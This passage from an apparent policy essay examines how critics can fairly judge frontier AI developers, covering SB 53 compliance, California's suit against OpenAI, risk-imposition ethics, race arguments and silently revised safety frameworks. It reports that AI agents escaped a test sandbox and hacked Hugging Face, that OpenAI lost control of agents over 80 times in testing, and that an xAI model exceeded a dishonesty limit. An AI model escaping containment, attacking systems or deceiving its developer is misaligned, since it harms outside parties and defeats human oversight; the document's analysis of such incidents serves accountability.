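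OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. The system cards did assess the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which contains the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI called that framework "the foundation" of its approach and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulations. It had already given the same account in May, when it published the newer document.

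The strength of the reply depends on the category. For biological and chemical weapons, the missing tiers are mostly just labels, because the tests for Tiers 2 and 3 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* are nearly the same as those for High and Critical. For cyberattacks, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating, Critical, so readers of the system card already knew the main conclusion. For harmful manipulation, the framework calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory" and defines no tiers that OpenAI could have assigned.

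The allegation is strongest on loss of control. The framework has three tiers for this risk, and OpenAI wrote in it that the company currently estimates the severity and probability of such harm. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of this risk. If OpenAI made an estimate for GPT-6 Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the result. If it didn't make one, it seems not to have followed its own framework.

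OpenAI still has a possible defence. It promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and described most of the loss-of-control tiers as provisional. SB 53 requires summaries of assessments but does not mention tiers. If the system cards report tests for deception or sabotage under other headings, a court might accept those tests as the assessment. The Midas Project has therefore raised a serious question about one category, but has not shown that OpenAI broke the law in all four.

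### What regulators have done

State officials have so far concentrated on a different event, in July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox during a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the start of October. He also said that his office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

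Bonta sued on 16 November. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Press accounts of the suit mention neither SB 53 nor the missing tiers, and no court has yet ruled on any of these issues.

Bonta may have preferred the older laws because SB 53 is poorly suited to the Hugging Face attack. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there are no reports that this attack hurt anyone. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. SB 53 also provides only for fines, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it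 tests its models and give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 as a bill but now seems to think the law is too weak. In June it proposed a federal framework based on state laws including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company asked the state in August to toughen the law. OpenAI therefore has little ground to object when critics judge it by SB 53.

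Other regulators are at an earlier stage. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, has opened an inquiry into the whole industry, and that fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack.

### Judging what a company said

A developer can also break the law by misleading people about safety, even where no AI statute covers its conduct. Every US state has a law against deceptive business practices. Courts generally ask whether a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. The state usually does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

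In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI partly on this ground, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that their attorneys general come from both parties and filed in courts across the country. Different judges may therefore reach different conclusions. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) summarises the alleged harms: dangerous medical advice, encouragement of paranoia, and coaching people to kill or hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

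To win on deception, the states will have to prove what OpenAI told the public and that it was misleading. Proof that ChatGPT harmed someone would not be enough. If Birch advertises a chatbot as "built with care", a court will probably treat this as a vague boast that nobody relies on. If it advertises that the chatbot never discusses suicide methods with children, a single transcript could prove the claim false. This gives companies a reason to be vague, just as criticism for broken promises does, although a company can also mislead people by leaving out something important.

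Bonta's suit applies the same kind of law to what OpenAI said about its testing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI wrote in its May 2026 framework that it runs its models in sandboxes and restricts their outgoing connections by default. Two months later, some of them got out. That alone does not make the statement false, but it would be misleading if OpenAI already knew that these safeguards often failed. According to the complaint, the company admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The charge of deception depends heavily on how many of those incidents came before the statement and who at OpenAI knew about them.

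OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also said, according to Myrow, that OpenAI had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe. The complaint about being singled out is fair if other developers made similar statements, had similar incidents and face no suit, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's statements were accurate. It may even help California prove that the danger was foreseeable, since OpenAI presumably knew about a problem that every major lab had identified.

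### What a verdict of legal or illegal settles

Criticism based on law passes the tests for arbitrariness more easily than most criticism. SB 53 was public three months before it took effect, and it applies to every company above the same limits, whether or not the company agrees. A judge hears both sides and can force a company to hand over evidence. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, thinks California's suit could produce a fuller account of what happened at Hugging Face. The public may never see that account if the parties settle before trial.

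Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, so critics cannot take a complaint to court themselves. They will also struggle to gather evidence, because the act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries of the incidents. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the act forbids companies to retaliate against them. Until the Attorney General acts, a critic who says "OpenAI broke the law" is giving their own reading of the statute and should say so.

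Equal application is also weaker than it looks, because each developer has to follow its own framework. Suppose one developer, Alder, promises outside testing of every model and misses one. Another, Birch, promises outside testing "where appropriate" and never does any. Alder can be fined, while Birch probably can't, even though it has done less testing. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Stelling and colleagues add that the law remains unclear about what would count as violating a framework. The EU Code limits developers' choice by setting a minimum for what a framework must contain.

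Complying with SB 53 does not show that a developer's precautions are adequate. California's legislators wrote in the act that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", and they left duties under other laws in place, so a developer could obey SB 53 and still lose a negligence case.

A violation also does not show that a model is dangerous. If a court fined OpenAI for leaving the cyber tier out of GPT-6 Astra's system card, the public would learn nothing new about the model's ability to hack, because OpenAI had already rated that ability Critical. A missing assessment of loss of control would be more serious, since readers could not tell how large the risk was. They could justifiably demand the assessment and blame OpenAI for withholding it, but they would still have no proof that the model was unsafe.

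Of the claims against OpenAI, the one for public nuisance depends most directly on how dangerous the testing is. California argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value. A court would have to weigh that risk regardless of what OpenAI had written in its frameworks.

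## Can the danger itself condemn a practice, whatever anyone promised?

Suppose Birch has promised nothing, operates where no AI law applies and is no worse than its competitors. A critic can still object that Birch's model might kill people who never agreed to that risk. Birch is acting wrongly if it imposes a serious risk on others without adequate justification.

Birch could hardly claim it knew of no danger, because developers describe the dangers themselves. OpenAI, for example, warns in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that a model at the Critical threshold for biology could lead to millions of deaths. It is harder to say how much risk is too much, and what would justify taking it.

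### Imposing risk on people who have not agreed

A man who puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger on a sleeping stranger has wronged her, even if the gun does not fire and she never finds out. But lighting a gas stove also imposes a tiny risk of death on the neighbours, and nobody thinks this requires their permission. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could say how small the probability of harm must be for an act to violate nobody's rights, though he suggested that the limit might be lower for worse harms.

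The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that it matters whether people impose similar risks on one another. Drivers endanger each other about equally, so none of them can complain about ordinary driving. A pilot endangers people on the ground who pose no similar risk to him, so he owes them compensation if he crashes into their house. Frontier developers are more like the pilot. A farmer who has never used a chatbot could die in an epidemic that someone started with a model's help, and she poses no such threat to the developer.

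In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk, which he thinks can be overridden if the risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the people exposed. Pedestrians can accept speeding ambulances, for example, because they may need one themselves. A developer could similarly argue that the farmer will benefit from medicines that AI helps to discover. This is the right kind of argument, but it justifies only the risks that the benefit requires. The value of the medicines doesn't excuse leaving out a safeguard that the developer could have included without losing them.

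Birch cannot ask eight billion people for their consent. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, proposes as a partial substitute that a developer facing such a decision seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow. He says the developer should at least involve people with no money or power at stake.

### Judge Hand's formula

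None of this determines how much a developer should spend on a particular precaution. Learned Hand, who also decided the tugboat case, offered a method in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew adjusted its mooring lines. The barge drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it, and sank with a cargo of government flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the man employed to look after it had gone ashore the day before.

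Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. He wrote that this depended on the probability that it would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). The owner was at fault if B was less than P times L. Crews were constantly shifting barges in the crowded wartime harbour, so Hand held that someone should have been aboard during working hours.

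P should be the amount by which a precaution lowers the probability of loss, because only the loss it prevents counts in its favour. The precaution is then required if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents.

Hand's formula doesn't depend on what others do or what anyone has promised. It is one way to define reasonable care, a standard that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to exercise reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation.

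Suppose Alder could run another month of tests, at a total cost of $50 million, to guard against a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. (US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so this equals about 75,000 deaths.) The tests break even if they lower the chance of the disaster by 1 in 20,000. If they lower it by 1 in 10,000, the expected saving is $100 million, and Alder ought to run them. If they lower it by 1 in 100,000, the expected saving is only $10 million, and Alder may skip them.

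The verdict therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure directly, and experts on AI risk often disagree by more than a factor of two. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, the median was 0.38%, and months of debate hardly narrowed the gap.

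Alder can't just adopt the estimate it prefers. If it thinks the high and low figures are equally likely to be right, the expected saving is halfway between them, at $55 million, and the tests are still barely worth running. Alder would have to be about 56% confident in the low figure before it could skip them. It would also have reason to pay up to $20 million for a study that revealed which figure was right, because half the time the study would spare it from spending $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million.

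Hand admitted in 1949 that courts can at best put a number on the cost of care, and often not even on that. His formula still helps locate a disagreement. A critic who says Alder should have run the tests implies that they would have lowered the risk by more than 1 in 20,000, and should be able to explain why. If Alder disagrees, it should be able to show how it reached its own estimate. A developer that never made an estimate can be criticised whatever the right number is.

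### Saunders's stricter test

Hand's formula treats a dollar saved by Alder as equal to a dollar lost by a stranger. This is reasonable when the same people bear the cost and the risk, but here Alder's shareholders save the money and outsiders bear most of the danger.

Saunders holds that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit", which is a stricter test than a favourable balance of benefit over risk. He imagines himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project, where some scientists feared that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations showed beyond reasonable doubt that it would not, and Saunders could have accepted the test on that evidence. He thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of ignition would probably have been too high.

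He thinks a developer's case for going ahead should count the harm to outsiders, examine risks as rigorously as benefits and undergo independent review. Benefits 1.1 times the risks would not be enough, but benefits ten times the risks might be, if the developer is confident its estimates are not off by a factor of ten.

Saunders had whole projects in mind, but his tentative tenfold margin can also be applied to Alder's tests. By skipping them, Alder saves $50 million and imposes an expected loss on everyone else. The saving would have to be at least ten times that loss:

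| Fall in the chance of disaster | Expected loss prevented | Due under Hand's formula? | Due with a tenfold margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | No | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | No | No |

The margin settles the dispute in the example because Alder has to run the tests under either estimate. It would not settle a dispute in which the experts' estimates were further apart.

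Saunders also ranks the evidence for a model's safety. A solid theory, like the one that settled the question about the atmosphere, comes near the top, but he doubts that AI researchers can produce one. A "safety case" ranks below that. It is an argument that dangerous behaviour cannot happen, and it must be broadly accepted by scientists and supported by tests. Extensive testing that fails to bring out dangerous abilities ranks lower, and an argument that no outsider has examined ranks lower still. "Vibes" come last, meaning the impression of people who have used the model a little and seen nothing alarming. Where catastrophe is possible, he considers it unacceptable to block one dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause, because the developer cannot know how many similar faults remain. Robinson made much the same complaint about iterative deployment.

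A strict burden can also harm people. If a model would speed up the search for a cure, patients may die during a delay they never agreed to. Saunders acknowledges that he fears the harms of action more than those of inaction, and thinks this appropriate when a failure would be irreversible. That is a good reason when the risk is extinction, which is permanent, whereas a delayed cure can still arrive. It is much weaker for harms such as a wave of online fraud, where Hand's formula seems strict enough.

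### Karnofsky's grey zone

Companies often cannot show whether a model's risk is low or high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects developers to stay in it for a long time. Anthropic entered it in May 2025 on the risk from biological and chemical weapons, and nine months later its long laboratory trial had not settled whether that risk was low or high.

When the evidence shows neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Developers must hold the model back if they have to show that it is safe, but they may go ahead if critics have to show that it is dangerous.

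There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on developers, who create the risk, profit from taking it, and hold most of the evidence. American law requires drug makers to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. Anthropic accepts the idea for the AI industry as a whole. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends requiring every frontier developer whose models pass certain thresholds to make a strong argument that the models will not cause a catastrophe. Ideally, third parties with authority over all of these developers would judge the arguments. Karnofsky, too, would support rules inspired by drug regulation if governments were willing to enforce them, but he objects to one company taking on the burden alone.

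The main objection to requiring developers to prove their models safe is that they might never be able to. A drug trial tests one substance for a few uses, whereas people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Demanding proof of safety could then amount to a ban. But a developer who is in doubt can add precautions instead of stopping or carrying on as before. In May 2025 Anthropic treated its inability to rule out the danger as reason enough to switch on stronger filters and security. The less burdensome a precaution is and the worse the possible harm, the less evidence of danger a critic should need before demanding it.

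If Alder releases a model from the grey zone, critics can fault it for going ahead without showing that the model was safe enough, and they don't need to prove danger. But they can't justifiably call the model dangerous, because nobody knows whether it is. They can also ask why Alder is in the grey zone. A company that ran the best available trial and got an unclear answer has a much better excuse than one that never looked.

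### "If we stop, someone worse will lead"

Developers can defend taking risks in a way that a tugboat owner could not. Anthropic argues that if one company paused to build safeguards while others moved ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. A critic may accept some of the claims this argument depends on and reject others.

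The argument assumes that rivals would carry on. Karnofsky believes that some unnamed companies not far behind the leaders would see another's pause as an opportunity. Early in 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Yet both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down later that year. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI halted some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and put its largest planned run on hold. In November, Anthropic delayed its next training run and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These examples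 show that a leading company can stop some of its work for weeks and still compete, but not that its rivals would match a pause of a year.

The rivals must also be able to take the lead. Saunders argues that a company close behind the leader may have got there by copying, in which case it will slow down when the leader does. Amodei partly concedes this when he writes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Saunders wants developers to keep checking how close a race really is. He thinks scientists who joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler should have wanted to end their work once Germany was no longer likely to build a bomb, and that they might have been able to learn this sooner.

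How much worse the rivals are also matters. Saunders thinks that some Western companies would handle dangerous technology more responsibly than others, but that the difference is uncertain and could change. Every company has an interest in overestimating it. Amodei argues against stopping for a different reason, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a reason not to let China take the lead, but it has little bearing on a pause that would only let another American company move ahead.

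A pause might also do some good even if nobody copied it. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. But Karnofsky thinks that in the grey zone, without strong evidence of danger, the company would look alarmist while its rivals found it easier to raise money and hire. He adds that a company calling for a general slowdown is more persuasive if it is in the lead than if it seems to have lost. Both predictions are plausible, and which came true would probably depend on the evidence of danger at the time.

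Finally, the argument assumes that a company should do whatever leaves the total risk lowest. The philosopher Bernard Williams questioned this reasoning in 1973 with the story of George, an unemployed chemist offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such work, but if he refuses, someone more zealous will take the job. Williams thought that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, which a calculation of overall results leaves out. Similarly, most people would still blame a burglar even if a more violent one would otherwise have broken in.

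Still, if the first burglar's presence did keep the second away, the householder might prefer to be robbed by the first. On Hansson's view, a careful developer could justify the risk it imposes if the people exposed to that risk were better off than they would be without the developer. The argument from rivals can therefore justify the risk, but the company has to show that the facts support it. Saunders's standard would require overwhelming evidence.

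Amodei himself limits the argument. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he does not make this depend on what its rivals would do.

### What the frameworks say about rivals

Both OpenAI and Anthropic account for competitors' conduct in their frameworks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements in response to a careless rival, on certain conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The clause soon drew criticism from, among others, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks (Fortune, 2025).

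Under OpenAI's stricter rule for the most dangerous models, the company must halt further development of any model that reaches the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that the company's model Astra might have reached that threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had already paused some work on the model, and it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

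Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's rewrite of its policy reversed the default. The old policy set strong safeguards that the company could lower because of its rivals, while the new one sets weaker safeguards that it may strengthen because of them. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and no more expensive, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

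Anthropic has rules for using what it calls "marginal risk analysis", the argument that its models add relatively little to the risks that other companies' models already pose. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, explain the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust that oversees the company must both approve the risk report. Anthropic has also committed to acknowledging when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

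### An excuse for everyone?

Any developer can argue that its own precautions would achieve little while its rivals take none. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar all lack a good filter against biological weapons, and the chance that someone causes a disaster with one of their models this year is 30 in 10,000. If only one company installs a filter, most attackers will switch to the other two, and the chance will fall only to 29 in 10,000. If all three install one, it will fall to 3 in 10,000. Each company can truthfully say that its filter alone would remove only a thirtieth of the risk, even though the three filters together would remove nine-tenths of it.

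Removing a thirtieth of the risk may still be worth a lot. A fall from 30 to 29 in 10,000 is a reduction of 1 in 10,000, which is worth $100 million under Hand's formula if the disaster would cost $1 trillion. If the filter costs $50 million, Alder ought to install it whatever Birch and Cedar do. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to ignore even tiny chances when the stakes are very high.

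The comparison with rivals is also more relevant to some dangers than to others. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one without a filter, so Birch's carelessness makes Alder's filter less useful. But Birch's carelessness doesn't excuse Alder for losing control of its own model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the fact that other companies' sandboxes might also have failed did not reduce the damage.

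A leading company is less able to argue that it adds little danger, because no rival's model can yet do what its newest one can. Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead partly addresses this objection. But the promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and in a close race two leaders can each cite the other as a reason not to delay. Leaders also influence how fast everyone else moves. Amodei hopes that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its good practices to attract staff and customers, and he thinks this works best if Anthropic is in the lead. Mowshowitz replies that a leading company also induces others to race towards superintelligence. He thinks this harm outweighs the benefit, particularly as Amodei admits that a company can encourage good practices from second place.

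Clauses about rivals can also lower standards throughout the industry. Suppose Birch's filter stops half of all attacks and Alder's stops 95%. Alder could weaken its filter to stop only 60% and still be more protective than Birch. Cedar could then cite Alder to justify weakening its own. OpenAI's promise not to meaningfully increase the overall risk is meant to prevent this, but once Birch's model is available, almost anything Alder does will seem to add little risk. Williams and Freund warn of a related danger, that escape clauses tempt companies to argue that they are adding only a small risk even when they aren't. They thought it more honest for Anthropic to drop its promise to pause than to keep it and rely on such a clause, but they worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

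A company that says it cannot stop alone has a strong reason to support a law that would make all companies slow down together. In March 2026 Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less to promote regulation than its own argument required. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require testing and limit how fast companies may use AI to build better AI. If a developer justifies taking risks by pointing to its rivals, then lobbies against rules that would bind them all, critics can fairly conclude that competition was never its real reason for taking those risks.

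## What must a shared standard be like before anyone can be held to it?

Two developers can agree that nobody should impose an unjustified risk on strangers and still disagree about whether a particular release does so. To settle such disputes they need a more specific standard, written down in a law, an industry code or a company's framework. Whether critics can fairly hold a company to that standard depends on how it is worded, how it is changed and whether anyone acts on it. Legal philosophers have worked out what laws must be like for people to be fairly held to them, and health-care ethicists have done the same for decisions that people will never all agree on.

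### King Rex's eight mistakes

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller imagined a king called Rex who wants to be a great lawgiver and fails in eight ways. At first Rex decides each dispute as it comes, and nobody can find a pattern in his decisions. He then writes a code but keeps it secret. When his subjects protest, he plans to decide each year's disputes at the start of the next year, with full reasons, so they would still learn his rules only after they had acted. His next code is public but unintelligible, and a clearer version contradicts itself. He replaces it with one that demands the impossible, such as appearing before the throne within ten seconds of a summons. Once he has a workable code, he amends it so often that nobody can keep up. When the code finally stops changing, Rex's judgments bear no relation to it.

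Fuller drew eight conditions from these failures. Rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to follow and reasonably stable, and officials should apply them as written. Fuller argued that judging people by secret or retroactive rules insults them, because it ignores their ability to understand rules and answer for their own faults (reprinted in Harmon's *Declaring Law* (2025)). He also thought that nobody could have a moral duty to obey a rule that was secret or "changed every minute" (quoted in Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024)).

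A company can't follow a rule it has no means of knowing, even if it has no dignity to insult. Developers have made some of Rex's mistakes themselves. Anthropic promised safeguards that it now thinks might be impossible without help from others, and issued five versions of its policy in 2026. xAI released a coding model that exceeded the dishonesty limit in its own framework.

Fuller's King Rex made rules for his subjects, who suffered when the rules were vague. When a developer writes its own framework, vague wording protects it, because the rules apply to the developer itself. Fuller's conditions therefore protect the public when a company sets its own standard, as well as protecting the company when a legislature or a critic sets it.

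Fuller distinguished law from "managerial direction", the instructions a superior gives to get a job done. A manager can change those instructions whenever the job changes, without consulting anyone outside. Safety frameworks mix the two, because they tell engineers what to do and the public what to expect. Stelling and colleagues concluded that current frameworks may be better for improving a company's own methods than for holding it to account. Much of the quarrel over Anthropic's promise to pause comes from this mixture. Karnofsky treated the policy as a working document that the company would naturally improve, while people who relied on it treated it more like a law.

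### When people disagree about the right answer

Fuller's conditions don't settle where a limit should be or who should set it. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin faced that problem in deciding which treatments a health service with a limited budget should pay for. Most people think the sickest patients should have some priority, but they disagree about how much when the same money would do more good for patients who are less ill. Daniels thinks no theory of justice is detailed enough to settle this. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, Daniels (2000) proposed looking for a fair process, which is easier to establish than agreement on principles.

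Badano (2017) sets out four conditions for the process in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*. Decision-makers must publish their decisions and their reasons. People who are willing to justify their own proposals to others must be able to accept those reasons as relevant. There must be a way to challenge a decision and have it revised. And someone must enforce these three conditions.

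Nobody can look up how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, and experts' estimates of the risk itself can differ tenfold. Procedure therefore matters here, whereas it hardly matters for an accountant's total, which anyone can check. People who cannot check a company's answer can still check whether the company looked at the evidence, gave its reasons and listened to objections. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, an article on the ethics of digital health, compares this to accepting a "not guilty" verdict as legitimate after a fair trial, even if one believes that the defendant did it.

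Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, both release models whose danger is unclear. Alder publishes its test results and its estimate of the risk, takes objections for a month, and strengthens one safeguard in response. Birch explains nothing. A critic who thinks both releases were too risky can make that complaint against both developers. The critic also has a second complaint against Birch, because it gave the people it endangered no reason to accept its decision and no chance to change it.

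Fuller wanted rules to be stable, while Daniels and Sabin want people to be able to revise decisions. These aims are compatible if a developer changes its standard through a known procedure, with notice and reasons. Together, they rule out changes that outsiders cannot follow and changes that a developer makes because a model has just failed a test.

Badano objects that a fair process can still go wrong. Almost anything can count as relevant, so decision-makers end up with long lists of considerations and no rule for weighing them. Badano's example is NICE, the body that decides which drugs Britain's National Health Service must fund. Daniels regards NICE as a success. Besides a drug's cost-effectiveness, NICE may consider how severe the disease is, how innovative the drug is and whether the patients are near the end of their lives. When these considerations conflict, its members have to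 rely on intuition. Nobody can fully explain an intuition, so habit or pressure from drug companies can influence the result without anyone noticing.

A developer could exploit the same weakness by publishing a list of relevant factors, such as test results, benefits to users and its rivals' progress, and then doing what it had meant to do anyway. It would help if the developer also published how much weight it gives each factor. If Alder states how large a benefit it would require for a given risk, outsiders can check whether it applies the same ratio to its next model. They can also look for a pattern over several releases, such as rivals' progress outweighing safety every time.

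Even an honest and open process may produce a standard that is far too lax, particularly if the people who bear the risk have no part in it. Fuller's conditions have the same limitation, since, as Hart pointed out, the rules for poisoning someone effectively could satisfy all eight. A good procedure gives outsiders a reason to tolerate a decision that reasonable people might dispute, but it cannot make a one in ten chance of catastrophe acceptable. Critics may still condemn such a risk because of the danger itself.

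### What an outsider can check

Suppose Alder's framework says, "If a model scores 40% or more on the attached virology test, the chief risk officer will halt its training within 48 hours, and we will publish the score within 30 days." Birch's says, "If a model shows concerning capabilities, we may consider pausing development as appropriate." Birch's wording is invented, but Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks are just as vague, even about decisions as serious as a pause, and that it was unclear who had the final say.

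| What an outsider might ask | Alder's clause | Birch's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model reached the trigger? | Compare the published score with 40% | Depends on what Birch finds "concerning" |
| Who has to act? | The chief risk officer | "We" |
| What must they do, and by when? | Halt training within 48 hours | Nothing, at no particular time |
| What would prove a breach? | A score of 40% and training that continued | No conduct could |

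Birch would comply if it paused, if it discussed a pause and decided against it, or if nobody ever raised the subject. A critic may think any of these unwise but cannot fairly accuse Birch of breaking its word.

Outsiders still depend on Alder for the score and can't see its computers. But an Alder employee who sees a score of 43% and a training run still going three days later knows that the company has broken its rule, and can show a regulator how. An employee at Birch can report only a feeling that someone should have acted.

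Precise wording also has risks. Alder may have picked the wrong number, its test may go out of date, and its staff may be tempted to repeat the test until the model scores 39%. Birch's clause at least allows for dangers that nobody foresaw. A developer can keep that flexibility and still give outsiders something to check. For example, it could apply Daniels and Sabin's approach by promising that if any evidence suggests a model may be too dangerous, the chief risk officer will decide within a week whether to pause and will publish the decision with reasons. Anyone could then see whether she had decided and argue with her reasons, though they couldn't prove from the clause that she had decided wrongly.

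Several developers have moved from wording like Alder's towards wording like Birch's. Zhu found that Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September 2025 Google DeepMind deleted the figure and the dates, leaving only "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. In June 2026 xAI replaced its 50% limit on dishonest answers with a general description of how it judges whether risks are acceptable, so critics can no longer cite that limit against it. Zhu also cites a developer that replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function".

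### How many changes do developers announce?

For *Silent Revision*, published in September 2026, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks (43 files), nine related documents, and every changelog, announcement or marked-up copy that explained a revision. Seven of the developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced the 710 commitments across twelve pairs of these versions.

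A commitment was any statement in which a company bound itself to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may". Each commitment in the older version was matched with its counterpart in the newer version and classed as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved to another document. Commitments with no counterpart in the older version counted as additions. A change was "material" if it altered the commitment's scope or trigger, who had to act, how firmly they were bound, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

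Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the developer's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change was announced. If the account mentioned the subject but left out the direction or the substance, the change was partly announced. For example, Microsoft had promised to discuss how to improve its framework every six months. It changed this to every twelve months and described the change as "adjusting the update cadence". If the developer did not mention a change even in general terms, the change was silent.

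The strict measure counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient measure does not. Suppose Alder makes 20 material changes and announces 7 fully, 7 partly and 6 not at all. The lenient rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%. The strict rate is 13 out of 20, or 65%.

The real figures are almost the same. Eight of the twelve pairs came with some account of the revision, and these eight contained 392 material changes. Readers could not have identified 252 of those changes (64%) on the strict count, or 118 (30%) on the lenient count. The strict rate ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which had published no account of its changes.

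These percentages depend on what counts as one change. If a developer loosens three related promises and mentions only the general subject, that counts as three changes, though many readers would see one. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the document, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The percentages also give every change equal weight. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite had a strict rate of 67%, yet the company explained the most important change, the end of its general promise to pause, at length. The changes it did not mention included dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

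Citing a single commitment can also make a policy look weaker than it is. Zhu classes Anthropic's 2024 revision as a silent weakening of the promise to pause, because one passage now committed the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" instead. But the policy in force in May 2025 still contained a promise to pause training if a model became too capable for the company's security.

### Which changes go unannounced?

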